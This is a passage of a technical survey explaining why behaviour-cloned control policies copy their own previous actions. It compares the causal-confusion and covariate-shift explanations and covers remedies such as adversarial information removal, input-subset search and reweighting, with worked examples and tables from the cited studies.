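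In the example, the inequality holds because 0.03 is greater than 0.01. If the light changed more often than once every 33 frames, the inequality would fail and training would favor the policy that reads the light. If the camera recorded the same drive at five times the frame rate, there would be one switch in 500 frames, and copying would be wrong on only 0.2% of them. Noisy demonstrations and complicated images also make training more likely to favor copying, because they raise the error on the left-hand side.

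The 2021 paper acknowledges that this argument is not fully rigorous. The argument compares only two policies, and a third that repeats its previous action except when the light changes could beat both. That policy would make no mistakes on the recording and would drive well. A network with a history can represent it, so we can't tell from the inequality whether training will find it.

### Six simulated bodies with velocity hidden

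Earlier experiments on causal confusion deliberately added the previous action to the policy's input, for instance by showing it on screen. Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy also copies the previous action when it has to infer that action itself. They used six standard MuJoCo control tasks. In five of them (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d), a simulated body has to move forward as fast as possible. In the sixth, Reacher, an arm has to touch a randomly placed target.

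The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, with access to the full state of the simulation. The learners saw only joint positions, without velocities or external forces, so a single frame lacked some of the information they needed. The number of demonstrated steps increased with the complexity of the body, from 1,000 for Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher to 200,000 for Humanoid.

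Wen and colleagues trained clones that received one frame, clones that received two, and recurrent clones that received the frames in sequence. The table gives average rewards over five training runs. Reacher's rewards are penalties, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 1300 | −38 | 275 | 587 | −79 | 363 |
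| Two frames | 1750 | 820 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 |
| Recurrent | −311 | 830 | 315 | 367 | −75 | 190 |
| Demonstrator | 2348 | 1336 | 1780 | 4963 | −10 | 2428 |

Clones given two frames outperformed those given one on every task except Humanoid, although the differences on Hopper and Humanoid were smaller than the variation between training runs. On HalfCheetah, the clones ran with two frames but went nowhere with one. So the study does not show that memory made these policies worse overall. Still, the two-frame clones performed far worse than the demonstrators on most tasks, earning 24% of the demonstrator's reward on Walker2d and 11% on Humanoid. Wen and colleagues argue that copying the previous action can hold a policy back even when memory improves it overall, and that comparing one frame with two would miss this.

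The recurrent clones did worse than the one-frame clones on Ant, Humanoid and Walker2d. If the previous action is the best available predictor of the next, training favors keeping it in the recurrent state, even though that state has limited room and might be expected to discard useless detail about the past.

### More predictable than the demonstrator

If a cloned policy relies on its past actions more than the demonstrator did, its next action should be easier to predict from them. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the demonstrator's runs and once on the clone's, and measured its squared error on runs the network had not seen.

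The action predictability ratio is the error in predicting the demonstrator's actions divided by the error in predicting the clone's. At a ratio of 1, the two are equally predictable, and at 10, predictions of the clone's actions have a tenth of the error. Wen and colleagues plot the logarithm of this ratio, but the plain ratio is easier to read. The table compares the ratios, calculated from the published errors, with the share of the demonstrator's reward that the two-frame clone earned. This share makes little sense for Reacher, where all rewards are negative.

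| Task | Error for demonstrator | Error for two-frame clone | Ratio | Share of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 11% |
| Ant | 0.0691 | 0.0066 | 10.5 | 75% |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0011 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24% |
| Reacher | 0.000015 | 0.000003 | 4.6 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 61% |

The clones were more predictable than the demonstrators on all six tasks. Their failures also looked like copying the previous action. A Walker2d clone fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

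Wen and colleagues report that the more predictable a clone's actions are, the less reward it earns. Humanoid and HalfCheetah, at the two ends of the table, fit this pattern well, but Ant has the second-highest ratio and also the highest share of reward. With only six tasks, this exception makes the relation uncertain, and the tasks differ in many other ways that affect reward.

A reviewer of the study by Wen and colleagues objected that a clone that minimises squared error tends to average out noise in the demonstrations, which would make its actions smoother and more predictable even if it never copied. At the reviewer's suggestion, Wen and colleagues tested a clone with no history. They gave this one-frame clone the full state, including velocities, so that it had as much information as the two-frame clone. On Humanoid its ratio was only 1.1, so averaging explains almost none of the two-frame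 clone's 38.5. On Ant it was 1.9, also far below the two-frame clone's. But on Reacher it was 4.4 and on HalfCheetah 3.0, nearly as high as with two frames. The test is therefore good evidence of copying on some of the tasks but weak evidence on Reacher and HalfCheetah. Later tests found the opposite pattern in some diffusion policies, whose actions depended less on the past than the demonstrator's did.

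### An adversary that removes surplus information

If copying holds these clones back, they should improve when they can no longer infer the previous action. Wen and colleagues tried to prevent that inference while still giving the policy its recent observations. They split the policy into an encoder E, which turns those observations into a list of numbers e_t called an embedding, and a decoder F, which turns the embedding into an action. They then trained a third network, the adversary D, to predict the previous action a_{t−1} from the embedding, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail.

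In this simple form, the method removes too much information. The copycat problem exists only because a_{t−1} and a_t are nearly always alike, so an embedding that contained nothing about the previous action would contain very little about the next one either. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action, a_t. The encoder is then penalized only if the embedding helps the adversary guess a_{t−1} better than it could from a_t alone.

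In the traffic light example, an adversary that is given the current action can predict that the previous one was the same, and it will be right on 99 frames out of 100 without using the embedding. The embedding can help only on frame 51, where the driver has just switched from brake to throttle. If it reveals that the car was braking, the adversary gets that frame right too, and the encoder is penalized. The penalty therefore applies on the frame where copying does harm, while on the other 99 the encoder can keep whatever predicts the next action.

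The design also includes an information bottleneck, which penalises the embedding for all the information it carries. The encoder outputs a mean μ_t and a spread for each number in the embedding, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. A penalty pulls the distribution towards a standard normal one, which is the same for every input and therefore carries no information. The encoder has to pay to depart from it, so it should do so only for details that improve the prediction. The full objective is

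min over E and F, max over D:  𝔼[ L(F(e_t), a_t) + λ · KL(p_E(e_t) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · L(D(μ_t, a_t), a_{t−1}) ]

L is the squared error and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The first term is ordinary behavioural cloning. The second is the bottleneck, where KL measures how far the embedding's distribution p_E is from the standard normal N(0, I). The third is the adversary's error with a minus sign, so the adversary raises the whole expression by predicting accurately, and the encoder lowers it by making those predictions worse. Wen and colleagues set α to 2 and λ to 0.001. Training needs only the recordings, without rollouts or further help from the demonstrator, but the designer must know in advance which variable the policy is misusing.

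The next table gives rewards for the full method and for versions with a part missing. The plain adversary is the version that does not receive a_t. For comparison, the last row shows DAgger, which used 1,000 extra labels from the demonstrator on each task except Humanoid, where it used 500,000.

| Policy | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
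| Two frames, no remedy | 1750 | 820 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 |
| Bottleneck only | 2030 | 1260 | 473 | 638 | −70 | 962 |
| Bottleneck and plain adversary | 1629 | 795 | 322 | 607 | −55 | 1310 |
| Adversary given a_t, no bottleneck | 1970 | 1260 | 683 | 696 | −57 | 929 |
| Full method | 2150 | 1250 | 1086 | 671 | −54 | 1296 |
| DAgger | 2240 | 1270 | 1120 | 812 | −15 | 2170 |

The full method more than doubled the reward on Walker2d, from 592 to 1296, and nearly quadrupled it on Hopper. On Ant and HalfCheetah it came within 10% of the demonstrator's reward. It used the same recordings and the same two frames as the plain clones, so their inputs already contained information they weren't using.

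The ablations complicate the copycat explanation. On Hopper both parts of the method matter, especially giving the adversary a_t, without which the reward drops from 1086 to 322. But the bottleneck alone does as well as the full method on HalfCheetah and nearly as well on Ant, even though it doesn't specifically target the previous action. This is consistent with the copycat explanation, because limiting information in general would also remove information about the previous action, but it is equally consistent with the history containing other distractions. On Walker2d, the plain adversary did as well as the full method.

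A direct test on Hopper supports the idea that training against the adversary removes information about the previous action from the embedding. Wen and colleagues trained a new network to recover the previous action from the embedding and the current action. Its error was 0.0004 with the plain clone's embedding and 0.0050 with the current action alone, so the plain clone had kept a lot of information about the previous action. With an embedding trained against the adversary, the error was 0.0060, no better than with the current action alone.

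The remedy also lowered the predictability ratio on all six tasks. On Reacher and Walker2d the ratio fell below 1, to about 0.5 and 0.8, so these policies were less predictable than the demonstrators. A low ratio doesn't guarantee a good policy, since one that acted at random would have the lowest ratio. On Humanoid, the remedy reached only 14% of the demonstrator's reward, and half a million labels from DAgger raised this to just 16%, so copying can't be the main obstacle there.

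### From joint positions to images

All of these results come from short lists of joint positions. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement from their method on images, and call causal confusion in image-based control an open question. The 2021 paper tested the method again with larger networks and retuned settings, on images of three of the same bodies. The method scored 735 on Hopper, against 740 for the plain two-frame clone. It was worse on Walker2d (534 against 614) and much worse on HalfCheetah (270 against 615).

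In the same experiments, the plain clones that learned from images still copied previous actions, with predictability ratios of about 1.4 on Hopper, 1.7 on HalfCheetah and 3.3 on Walker2d. Chuang and colleagues blame the adversarial training, which they consider hard to do on such large inputs. An image contains many traces of recent motion, and an encoder that has to hide all of them from an adversary may lose much other information. Later methods, such as the one in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), aim to reduce copying in other ways.

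Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They write that each case has so far needed its own fix and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. *BPP* examines a separate question for diffusion policies with action chunks, which is whether the shortcut explains why current robot policies have trouble with long histories.

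### Why held-out error misses the fault

Held-out recordings come from the same demonstrator as the training recordings, so the demonstrator also chose the previous action in them. Copying that action works equally well on both sets, so the error is low on both, and Chuang and colleagues state that the copycat problem is not a form of overfitting. More data of the same kind, the usual remedy for overfitting, would not help, because a thousand recordings of the traffic light would still have one switch in every hundred frames.

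Wen and colleagues found that the two-frame clone had a lower held-out error than the remedied policy on all six of their tasks but always earned less reward. On Walker2d, the errors were 0.014 for the two-frame clone, 0.023 for the remedied policy and 0.041 for the one-frame clone. Anyone choosing by held-out error would have taken the two-frame clone, which earned a reward of 592, over the remedied policy, which earned 1296. On Reacher, the remedied policy had a higher error than even the one-frame clone but earned the most reward of the three.

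This kind of mismatch isn't proof of copying. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies without history on simulated robot-arm tasks and found that success generally held up or kept rising long after the held-out loss had begun to worsen, so held-out loss is evidently a poor guide to performance for other reasons too. They list the harm that history can do among the unexplained puzzles of behavioural cloning.

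Held-out error is more informative when split into frames where the action changes and frames where it doesn't. When the 2021 paper did this for driving in CARLA, the policy with a history had lower errors than the one-frame policy on ordinary frames but higher errors on frames where the driver's action changed unexpectedly. Those frames are few, so they barely affect the average, but they include the moments when the driver brakes for a red light or begins a turn.

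Altering the input can also reveal copying without a rollout. Chuang and colleagues took held-out driving frames in which the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, then replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, so that the car seemed to have been standing still. The current view of the road was unchanged, but an ordinary behavior-cloned policy that sees past frames switched to stopping in 41% of cases. Some of these switches may be a reaction to the odd input, since even the policy with the best remedy they tested switched in 16%. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for measuring how often one copies.

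In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) used a similar test to explain why a drone policy failed. Lee trained the policy to fly a simulated quadcopter through forests, using about 5.5 million frames from a planner that knew where the trees were. The policy received a camera image with depth, the goal, the measured velocity and the last velocity command. On held-out frames, the median error of its next command was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions, crashing in about half of them and running out of time in the rest.

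Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the image or the goal changed the policy's output command by 0.01 metres per second. Replacing the last command changed the output by 0.85 metres per second and brought it close to the correct command for the other frame. The policy relied almost entirely on its own last command. When Lee trained another version without that input, it copied the measured velocity instead and also failed all 60 missions.

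## Causal confusion or covariate shift: two explanations

Researchers disagree about why a policy copies its own last action, as Lee's drone policy did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) argues that the policy has mistaken a by-product of the demonstrator's action for its cause. Two years later, Spencer and colleagues replied that the failure is ordinary covariate shift, made worse by too little data or too limited a model. The first explanation implies that designers should find and remove the misleading inputs, while the second implies that they can keep those inputs if the data and the model are good enough.

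### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan and colleagues imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

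Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and a pedestrian steps into the road ten times, for 20 frames each time. The driver brakes in exactly those frames. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier.

| | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the road | 10 frames, driver brakes | 190 frames, driver brakes |
| Road clear | 790 frames, driver continues | 10 frames, driver continues |

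A policy that follows the brake light is wrong in 20 frames, or 2%. In a rollout, the policy's own braking controls the light, so it never brakes if it starts with the brake off and never moves if it starts with the brake on.

### Causes, nuisance variables and interventions

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The policy's input X_t consists of n separate factors. Some, such as the pedestrian, cause the demonstrator's action A_t and have arrows to it. De Haan and colleagues call the others, such as the light, nuisance variables, and these have no arrow to A_t. The previous input and action, Z_t = (X_{t−1}, A_{t−1}), have arrows to the factors in X_t.

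These last arrows create the misleading correlation. The driver braked a frame ago, which turned on the light, and the pedestrian who was there then is probably still there, causing the driver to brake now. De Haan and colleagues therefore call Z_t a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. In a rollout the policy chooses A_{t−1}, which changes how the light relates to the correct action but leaves the arrow from pedestrian to braking unchanged.

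De Haan and colleagues use notation from causal inference to separate the two kinds of relation. P(A | X) is the probability of an action when someone observes the input X, and P(A | do(X)) is its probability when someone sets X by hand. If a mechanic wired the brake light to stay on, the driver would not brake any more often. They treat every shift in the policy's inputs as such an intervention, and conclude that a policy is fully robust to these shifts only if it relies solely on the true causes.

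A short proof supports this. Suppose a learned causal model gives the same P(A | do(X)) as the demonstrator for every possible input, and neither contains accidental cancellations that hide an influence. An input without an arrow to the action has no effect when someone sets it, so the two models must have the same arrows. This condition is stricter than a policy needs to act well in practice, because the policy needs the right actions only in the situations its own rollouts reach. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) proposes making P(A | do(X)) the training objective, but leaves that to future research.

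De Haan and colleagues found that statistics on the recordings alone could not identify the causes of the actions in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They measured how much information each input carries about the action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance variable, the previous action, carried 0.654. Once they took the past Z_t into account, all three fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none was a cause. The test fails because the car's present state follows almost entirely from its past state and action, so it adds almost nothing to them. Dynamics this predictable are common in control tasks, and they conclude that a learner has to intervene to find the causes.

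### Five tasks with the previous action added

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tested whether the confusion occurs in practice by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input of cloned policies on MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. On MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number in the input, and the comparison policy received random noise in its place. In the games, it was a small white digit on the screen, which the comparison policy did not see. Both policies had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, and in the games both received two consecutive frames.

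All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the reward of policies that didn't see the previous action approached the demonstrator's. Policies that did see it needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it in the range tested. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit had the lower held-out loss but still earned less reward. De Haan and colleagues connect this to memory by reprinting results from a driving study, in which giving the policy a history improved its held-out predictions but worsened its driving.

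The added input stood in for information a memory might provide, but in an unusually convenient form. These networks received the previous action directly, while those that Wen and colleagues tested had to work it out from earlier frames.

### A search among subsets of the inputs

If the trouble is that the policy uses the wrong inputs, the remedy is to find the right ones. With n inputs there are 2^n possible sets of causes: 8 for MountainCar's three inputs, 16,384 for Hopper's 14, and over a billion for the 30 that de Haan and colleagues used in Pong. Training a separate policy for each set is out of the question, so they train one network for all of them. At each training step they draw a random list G of ones and zeros, which keeps some inputs and blanks out the rest:

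π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. The network f also receives G, so it can distinguish a blanked input from one whose value is zero. After training, each choice of G gives a different policy, and the remaining task is to choose among them.

In the first form of the search, the agent runs the policy for one subset, records the total reward, and tries another. A linear regression over these runs gives each input a weight, roughly the reward gained by including it, and the search draws subsets with high total weight more often. For n inputs, this takes n weights instead of a score for each of the 2^n subsets, but an additive score can miss inputs that are useful only in combination. The second form needs no reward. It collects states from rollouts, picks those where the policies for different subsets disagree most, asks the demonstrator what to do there, and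 favours the subsets whose policies match the answers.

Searching by reward worked better. On MountainCar and Hopper it found the true causes and closed most of the gap within tens of runs. GAIL, an imitation method that trains the policy against a network trained to distinguish the policy's runs from the demonstrator's, took about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 roughly independent numbers, which lowered the reward somewhat. On Pong and UpNDown, the search did as well as a policy with the same compression and no digit in its images. It also improved results on Enduro. In Pong it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit.

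Asking the demonstrator a few questions closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, but DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The questions did not help on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the demonstrator does not reliably predict reward.

So the method gives up the main convenience of behavioural cloning, which is needing only recordings. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, one reviewer doubted that it is safe to run half-trained policies in the real world just to score them, and pointed out that people may find it hard to say what they would do in a state shown out of context. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid running half-trained policies or questioning people, and need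 only control over how each demonstration starts. They vary the starting state and check whether any part of it is statistically related both to an input and to the demonstrator's next few actions. If none is, they hide that input from the policy. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method never hides a true cause, but they demonstrate it only on two small tasks, CartPole and Reacher.

The search also assumes that causes and nuisance variables arrive as separate inputs. De Haan and colleagues tested this by rotating MountainCar's three inputs so that each blended all three. The score, where closer to zero is better, worsened from −137 to −145 when they searched by reward and from −140 to −165 when they asked the demonstrator. The assumption is a serious limitation for a policy with memory. An earlier camera frame shows both how fast the gap to the next car is closing and what the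 driver was doing, so neither keeping the whole frame nor dropping it is right.

### With everything in view, no confounder

Spencer and colleagues accept that such policies fail but disagree about why. Under the standard definition, an input X and an action A are confounded only if P(A | X) differs from P(A | do(X)), meaning that the demonstrator's actions are distributed differently when X is merely observed than when an experimenter sets it. Every relevant variable is observed in the tasks of de Haan and colleagues, and Spencer and colleagues "failed to find true confounders" in them.

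The pedestrian example supports them. Taken alone, the light is strongly correlated with braking, but within each row of the table the driver does the same thing whether the light is on or off. The light therefore gives no further information about braking to a policy that also sees the pedestrian. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general theorem that behavioural cloning can match the demonstrator if there are no unobserved confounders and the policy's inputs include everything that determined the demonstrator's actions.

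Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to finite data, a misspecified model, or both. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the demonstrator's behavior. Such a model must make mistakes somewhere, and training can concentrate them in the few frames where the light and the pedestrian indicate different actions. Feedback then compounds those mistakes, because they lead the policy into more situations of the same kind.

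Their argument also requires the data to cover every combination of inputs. Suppose the light came on in the very frame in which the driver brakes. The two cells of ten frames would then be empty, and "brake for the light" and "brake for the pedestrian" would fit any number of recordings equally well. Choosing between them would require outside knowledge or some kind of intervention, as de Haan and colleagues maintain.

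Spencer and colleagues also reran behavioural cloning on standard tasks, with and without the previous action as an input. They used 25 demonstrations per task and trained more thoroughly. The table gives average rewards.

| Task | Demonstrator | Clone without previous action | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
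| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 | 4388 | 4338 |
| Ant | 4186 | 3353 | 2919 |
| Walker2d | 5496 | 5349 | 4451 |

In the rerun, adding the previous action made no real difference on MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found clear harm. This is good evidence that the harm is avoidable on that task. But MountainCar is the only task for which both papers report a clone with the previous action added, because the rerun includes Hopper only without it and has no Atari games. The previous action may also be harmful on other tasks. Adding it lowered average reward by 17% on Walker2d and 13% on Ant, although results varied so much between runs that neither drop is conclusive.

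Spencer and colleagues also cite the experiments of Wen and colleagues as evidence that a better model was enough, saying that a clone with an information bottleneck and no adversary did about as well as DAgger. That is true for HalfCheetah and roughly true for Ant, but on Hopper and Walker2d the clone earned less than half of DAgger's reward.

### Easy, hard and in between

If the model and the data are what matter, imitation problems should differ in difficulty according to both. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

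In the easy regime, the model can represent the demonstrator exactly, so enough data drives the error ε to zero and plain cloning is enough. Spencer and colleagues place most of the field's usual benchmarks in this regime, which would explain why cloning does so well on them. Foster and colleagues later strengthened the case for this regime with their result on the logarithmic objective.

In the hard regime, the model cannot represent the demonstrator, and the learner reaches states that the demonstrator never visited. The recordings don't show how to recover from these states, so in the worst case the total loss grows with T²ε unless the demonstrator supplies new labels. The brake-light example without a delay belongs in this regime if the network is also imperfect. When the policy brakes on a clear road, its input shows a clear road with the brake light on, a combination that never appears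 in the recordings.

The regime in between, which they call "Goldilocks", also has an imperfect model, but the demonstrator visits every state that the learner will reach, if only rarely. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the learner visits a state and how often the demonstrator does. The extra cost of a cloned policy is then at most

min(TCuε, T²ε)

where T is the length of the run and u, as before, is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator then takes over. The first term follows in three steps. The policy errs at a rate of ε on the demonstrator's states. It meets no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator did, so it errs at a rate of at most Cε on its own. Each of these errors costs at most u, and there are T steps.

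With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 5, compared with 100 from the T² term alone. Once C × u reaches T, the first term is no smaller than the T² term. A policy that copies its last action can easily have a large C. In the pedestrian example, the policy that follows the light keeps braking if it starts with the brake on. If pedestrians appear as often as in the recording, it spends 80% of its time on a clear road with the light on. The driver spent 1% of the time there, so C is 80.

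Later theory confirms that an imperfect model is a problem in its own right. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the usual kind of objective, which scores one predicted step at a time. They prove that for any such objective, the worst-case error relative to the best policy the model can represent grows at least in proportion to the length of the run. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but using it requires a different kind of objective.

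### Reweighting the recordings with a simulator

For the middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which needs a simulator but no new labels from the demonstrator. The simplest version runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates, for each recorded state, the ratio of how often the policy visits it to how often the demonstrator did. It then multiplies the training error on each state by that ratio and retrains the policy. It repeats these steps because the new policy visits different states.

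Reweighting would raise the brake-light policy's error rate from 2% to 80%. Its mistakes on a clear road with the light on occur in only 1% of the recorded frames, but those frames get a weight of 80. Its other mistakes occur with the light off, which never happens in its own runs, so they get a weight of zero. A policy that ignores the light and misjudges the pedestrian in 3% of frames, spread evenly, would still have an error rate of 3%. Ordinary cloning therefore selects the policy that follows the light, but cloning with these weights would select the one that ignores it.

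This form guarantees an extra cost of at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ measures the error in the estimated ratios. The bound no longer includes C, but ε is now the *weighted* error, which may be much harder to keep small. Very large ratios are also difficult to estimate, so in practice Spencer and colleagues shrink them towards 1. A second variant trains the policy to reach the same next states as the demonstrator, which works only if the policy can recover from a mistake in a single step. A third combines the two ideas.

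The paper gives proofs for ALICE but no experiment showing that it improves a policy. Cloning already came close to the demonstrator on most of the benchmarks, so there was little left to correct. Spencer and colleagues call for harder benchmarks.

### More data, larger models and the learner's own runs

The two explanations predict different effects from more data and larger networks. If a policy has learned the wrong cause, more recordings of the same kind are unlikely to correct it, and a larger network may only get better at detecting past actions. If the problem is finite data or a limited model, more data and a larger network should both help, at least where the recordings cover the necessary combinations. With a hundred times as much driving, the light and the pedestrian would still indicate different actions in 2% of frames, but there would be 2,000 such frames instead of 20, and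 a sufficiently capable network could learn from them.

The evidence so far leans towards Spencer and colleagues' account. Some of de Haan and colleagues' own policies caught up when trained on many more demonstrations, which is hard to explain if data cannot correct the confusion. The policies that never caught up are consistent with either account. More recently, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* that game-playing policies relied more on true causes as data and networks grew.

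The two sides' practical advice overlaps more than the dispute suggests. Both distrust held-out error and want to know how the learner behaves when it runs on its own. De Haan and colleagues use those runs to choose inputs, while Spencer and colleagues use them to reweight the data or, in the hard regime, to collect new labels with DAgger. They differ most over past actions that the demonstrator did use. Spencer and colleagues consider these essential in many tasks, for example to keep control smooth, so they would rather correct the training than remove past actions from the input. De Haan and colleagues' search over subsets of inputs could also keep such an input, but it can't keep only the useful part.

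### Where hidden variables change the answer

Spencer and colleagues grant that the causal account is right when the demonstrator acts on something the policy cannot observe. In that case, even unlimited data does not help. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. They note that the 2019 study assumed a fully observed state, and they treat errors from limited coverage as a different problem from hidden confounding.

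Reweighting cannot correct for hidden confounding either. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, prove this with an example in which an agent chooses once between an exposed and a sheltered route. The demonstrator knows which way it is facing. The learner has only a compass, which an unseen wind can deflect. In the recordings the compass helps predict the demonstrator's choice, so a clone follows it. When the wind blows three-quarters of the time instead of a quarter, the clone's success rate falls from 69% to 40%. A clone without the compass exactly matches the demonstrator's success rate, which falls from 75% to 58%.

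Weights make no difference here because the clone can choose its action separately for each compass reading. Giving one reading more weight does not change which action best matches the recordings for that reading or any other. A correction like ALICE can help when a limited model or limited data forces a trade-off between situations, because the weights then determine which ones the policy gets right.

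Choosing the right inputs has the opposite limitation, since it does not address drift. Tagor and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes in a hidden wind, and removed the misleading compass from its inputs. In a medium maze, the clone succeeded in 78% of runs and the demonstrator in 88%. In a large maze, these rates fell to 40% and 56%. The clone followed the demonstrator's path at first, then drifted away and could not recover. A method that used the same inputs but also learned from its own runs reached 59% in the large maze.

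## When the demonstrator knows something the learner cannot see

Some hidden facts stay fixed for a whole run, which gives a policy with memory time to infer them. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down even where the ice is invisible. A self-driving car that learns from recordings of their driving doesn't have the forecast, so it has to infer the ice from the drive itself, for instance from how much the tyres slip.

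Researchers use the term "context" for a fact that the demonstrator can see but the learner cannot, such as whether a road is icy. A memoryless policy can only mix the behaviour for icy roads with the behaviour for dry ones, while a history-conditioned policy can do better as it gathers evidence about the road.

The history also contains the car's own speed. In the recordings, a high speed was good evidence that there was no ice, because the driver knew the forecast. When the policy drives, a high speed shows only that the policy chose to go fast, perhaps by chance in the first few seconds. A cloned policy can still treat that speed as evidence that there is no ice, and so keep going fast.

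### Prize or frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion. Its smallest example has two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings that omit this knowledge correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize.

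Now the model has to open a box itself. It picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is in whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is 1/2.

The demonstrator's choice is evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused the choice. Nothing about the location caused the model's choice, so Ortega and colleagues argue that the model should treat its own past actions as interventions, in the sense of the do-notation above. If c is the context, a the action and o what the learner then observes, the two ways of updating are:

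action as evidence: P(c | a, o) ∝ P(c) × P(a | c) × P(o | c, a)

action as intervention: P(c | do(a), o) ∝ P(c) × P(o | c, a)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The second line drops P(a | c), the probability that an informed demonstrator would choose a in context c. It still accounts for the action's effects, so a model that opens box 1 and finds a frog learns that the prize is in box 2.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, or "arms", one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator pulled the best arm 60% of the time. Each kind of learner had three runs of 20 pulls. The learner that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on the best arm in one run and on a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only five of the 20 pulls paid out. The learner that treated its own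 pulls as interventions tried more arms at first and had moved to the best one by the end of each run.

Past actions don't always mislead the learner. If the learner can see the context, its past actions add no information about the context, and both formulas give the same predictions. The difference is also small if the observations soon reveal the context, as when a camera shows which task is laid out on the table. Vuorio and colleagues add that the difference depends on how much of the evidence about the context comes from the demonstrator's choices and how much from the world's response. The problem is worst when the demonstrator is consistent and the world is noisy, or when the context always affects the demonstrator but only sometimes affects the world. An example of the second case is a driver who slows down for a whole journey because of ice on two bends.

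### Five arms and one bad pull

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study a version of the same problem with K arms, one of which is correct for the whole run. The demonstrator knows which one, but pulls a random other arm with probability e. Each pull produces a signal, positive for the correct arm and negative for any other, but the signal is flipped with probability f. The learner sees only the pulls and the signals.

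Take five arms, a demonstrator error e of 0.1 and a feedback error f of 0.3. The learner pulls an arm at random and gets a negative signal. If it treats the pull as the demonstrator's, the probability that this arm is correct is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

The 0.025 is the demonstrator's chance of pulling one particular wrong arm. If the learner leaves out the demonstrator's probabilities, the answer is

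0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 3.1 ≈ 10%

Both learners started at 20%. The signal said "wrong arm", and the first learner became much more confident in the arm anyway. Further pulls of the same arm make the difference larger:

| Negative signals in a row from one arm | Pulls treated as the demonstrator's | Pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 79% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |
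| 3 | 99.9% | 2% |

After the first negative signal, a learner that imitates the demonstrator under these probabilities repeats its pull 72% of the time in the first case and 11% in the second. The 72% is accurate for the recordings, where demonstrators repeat a pull that often after a negative signal, usually because the arm was correct and the signal was wrong.

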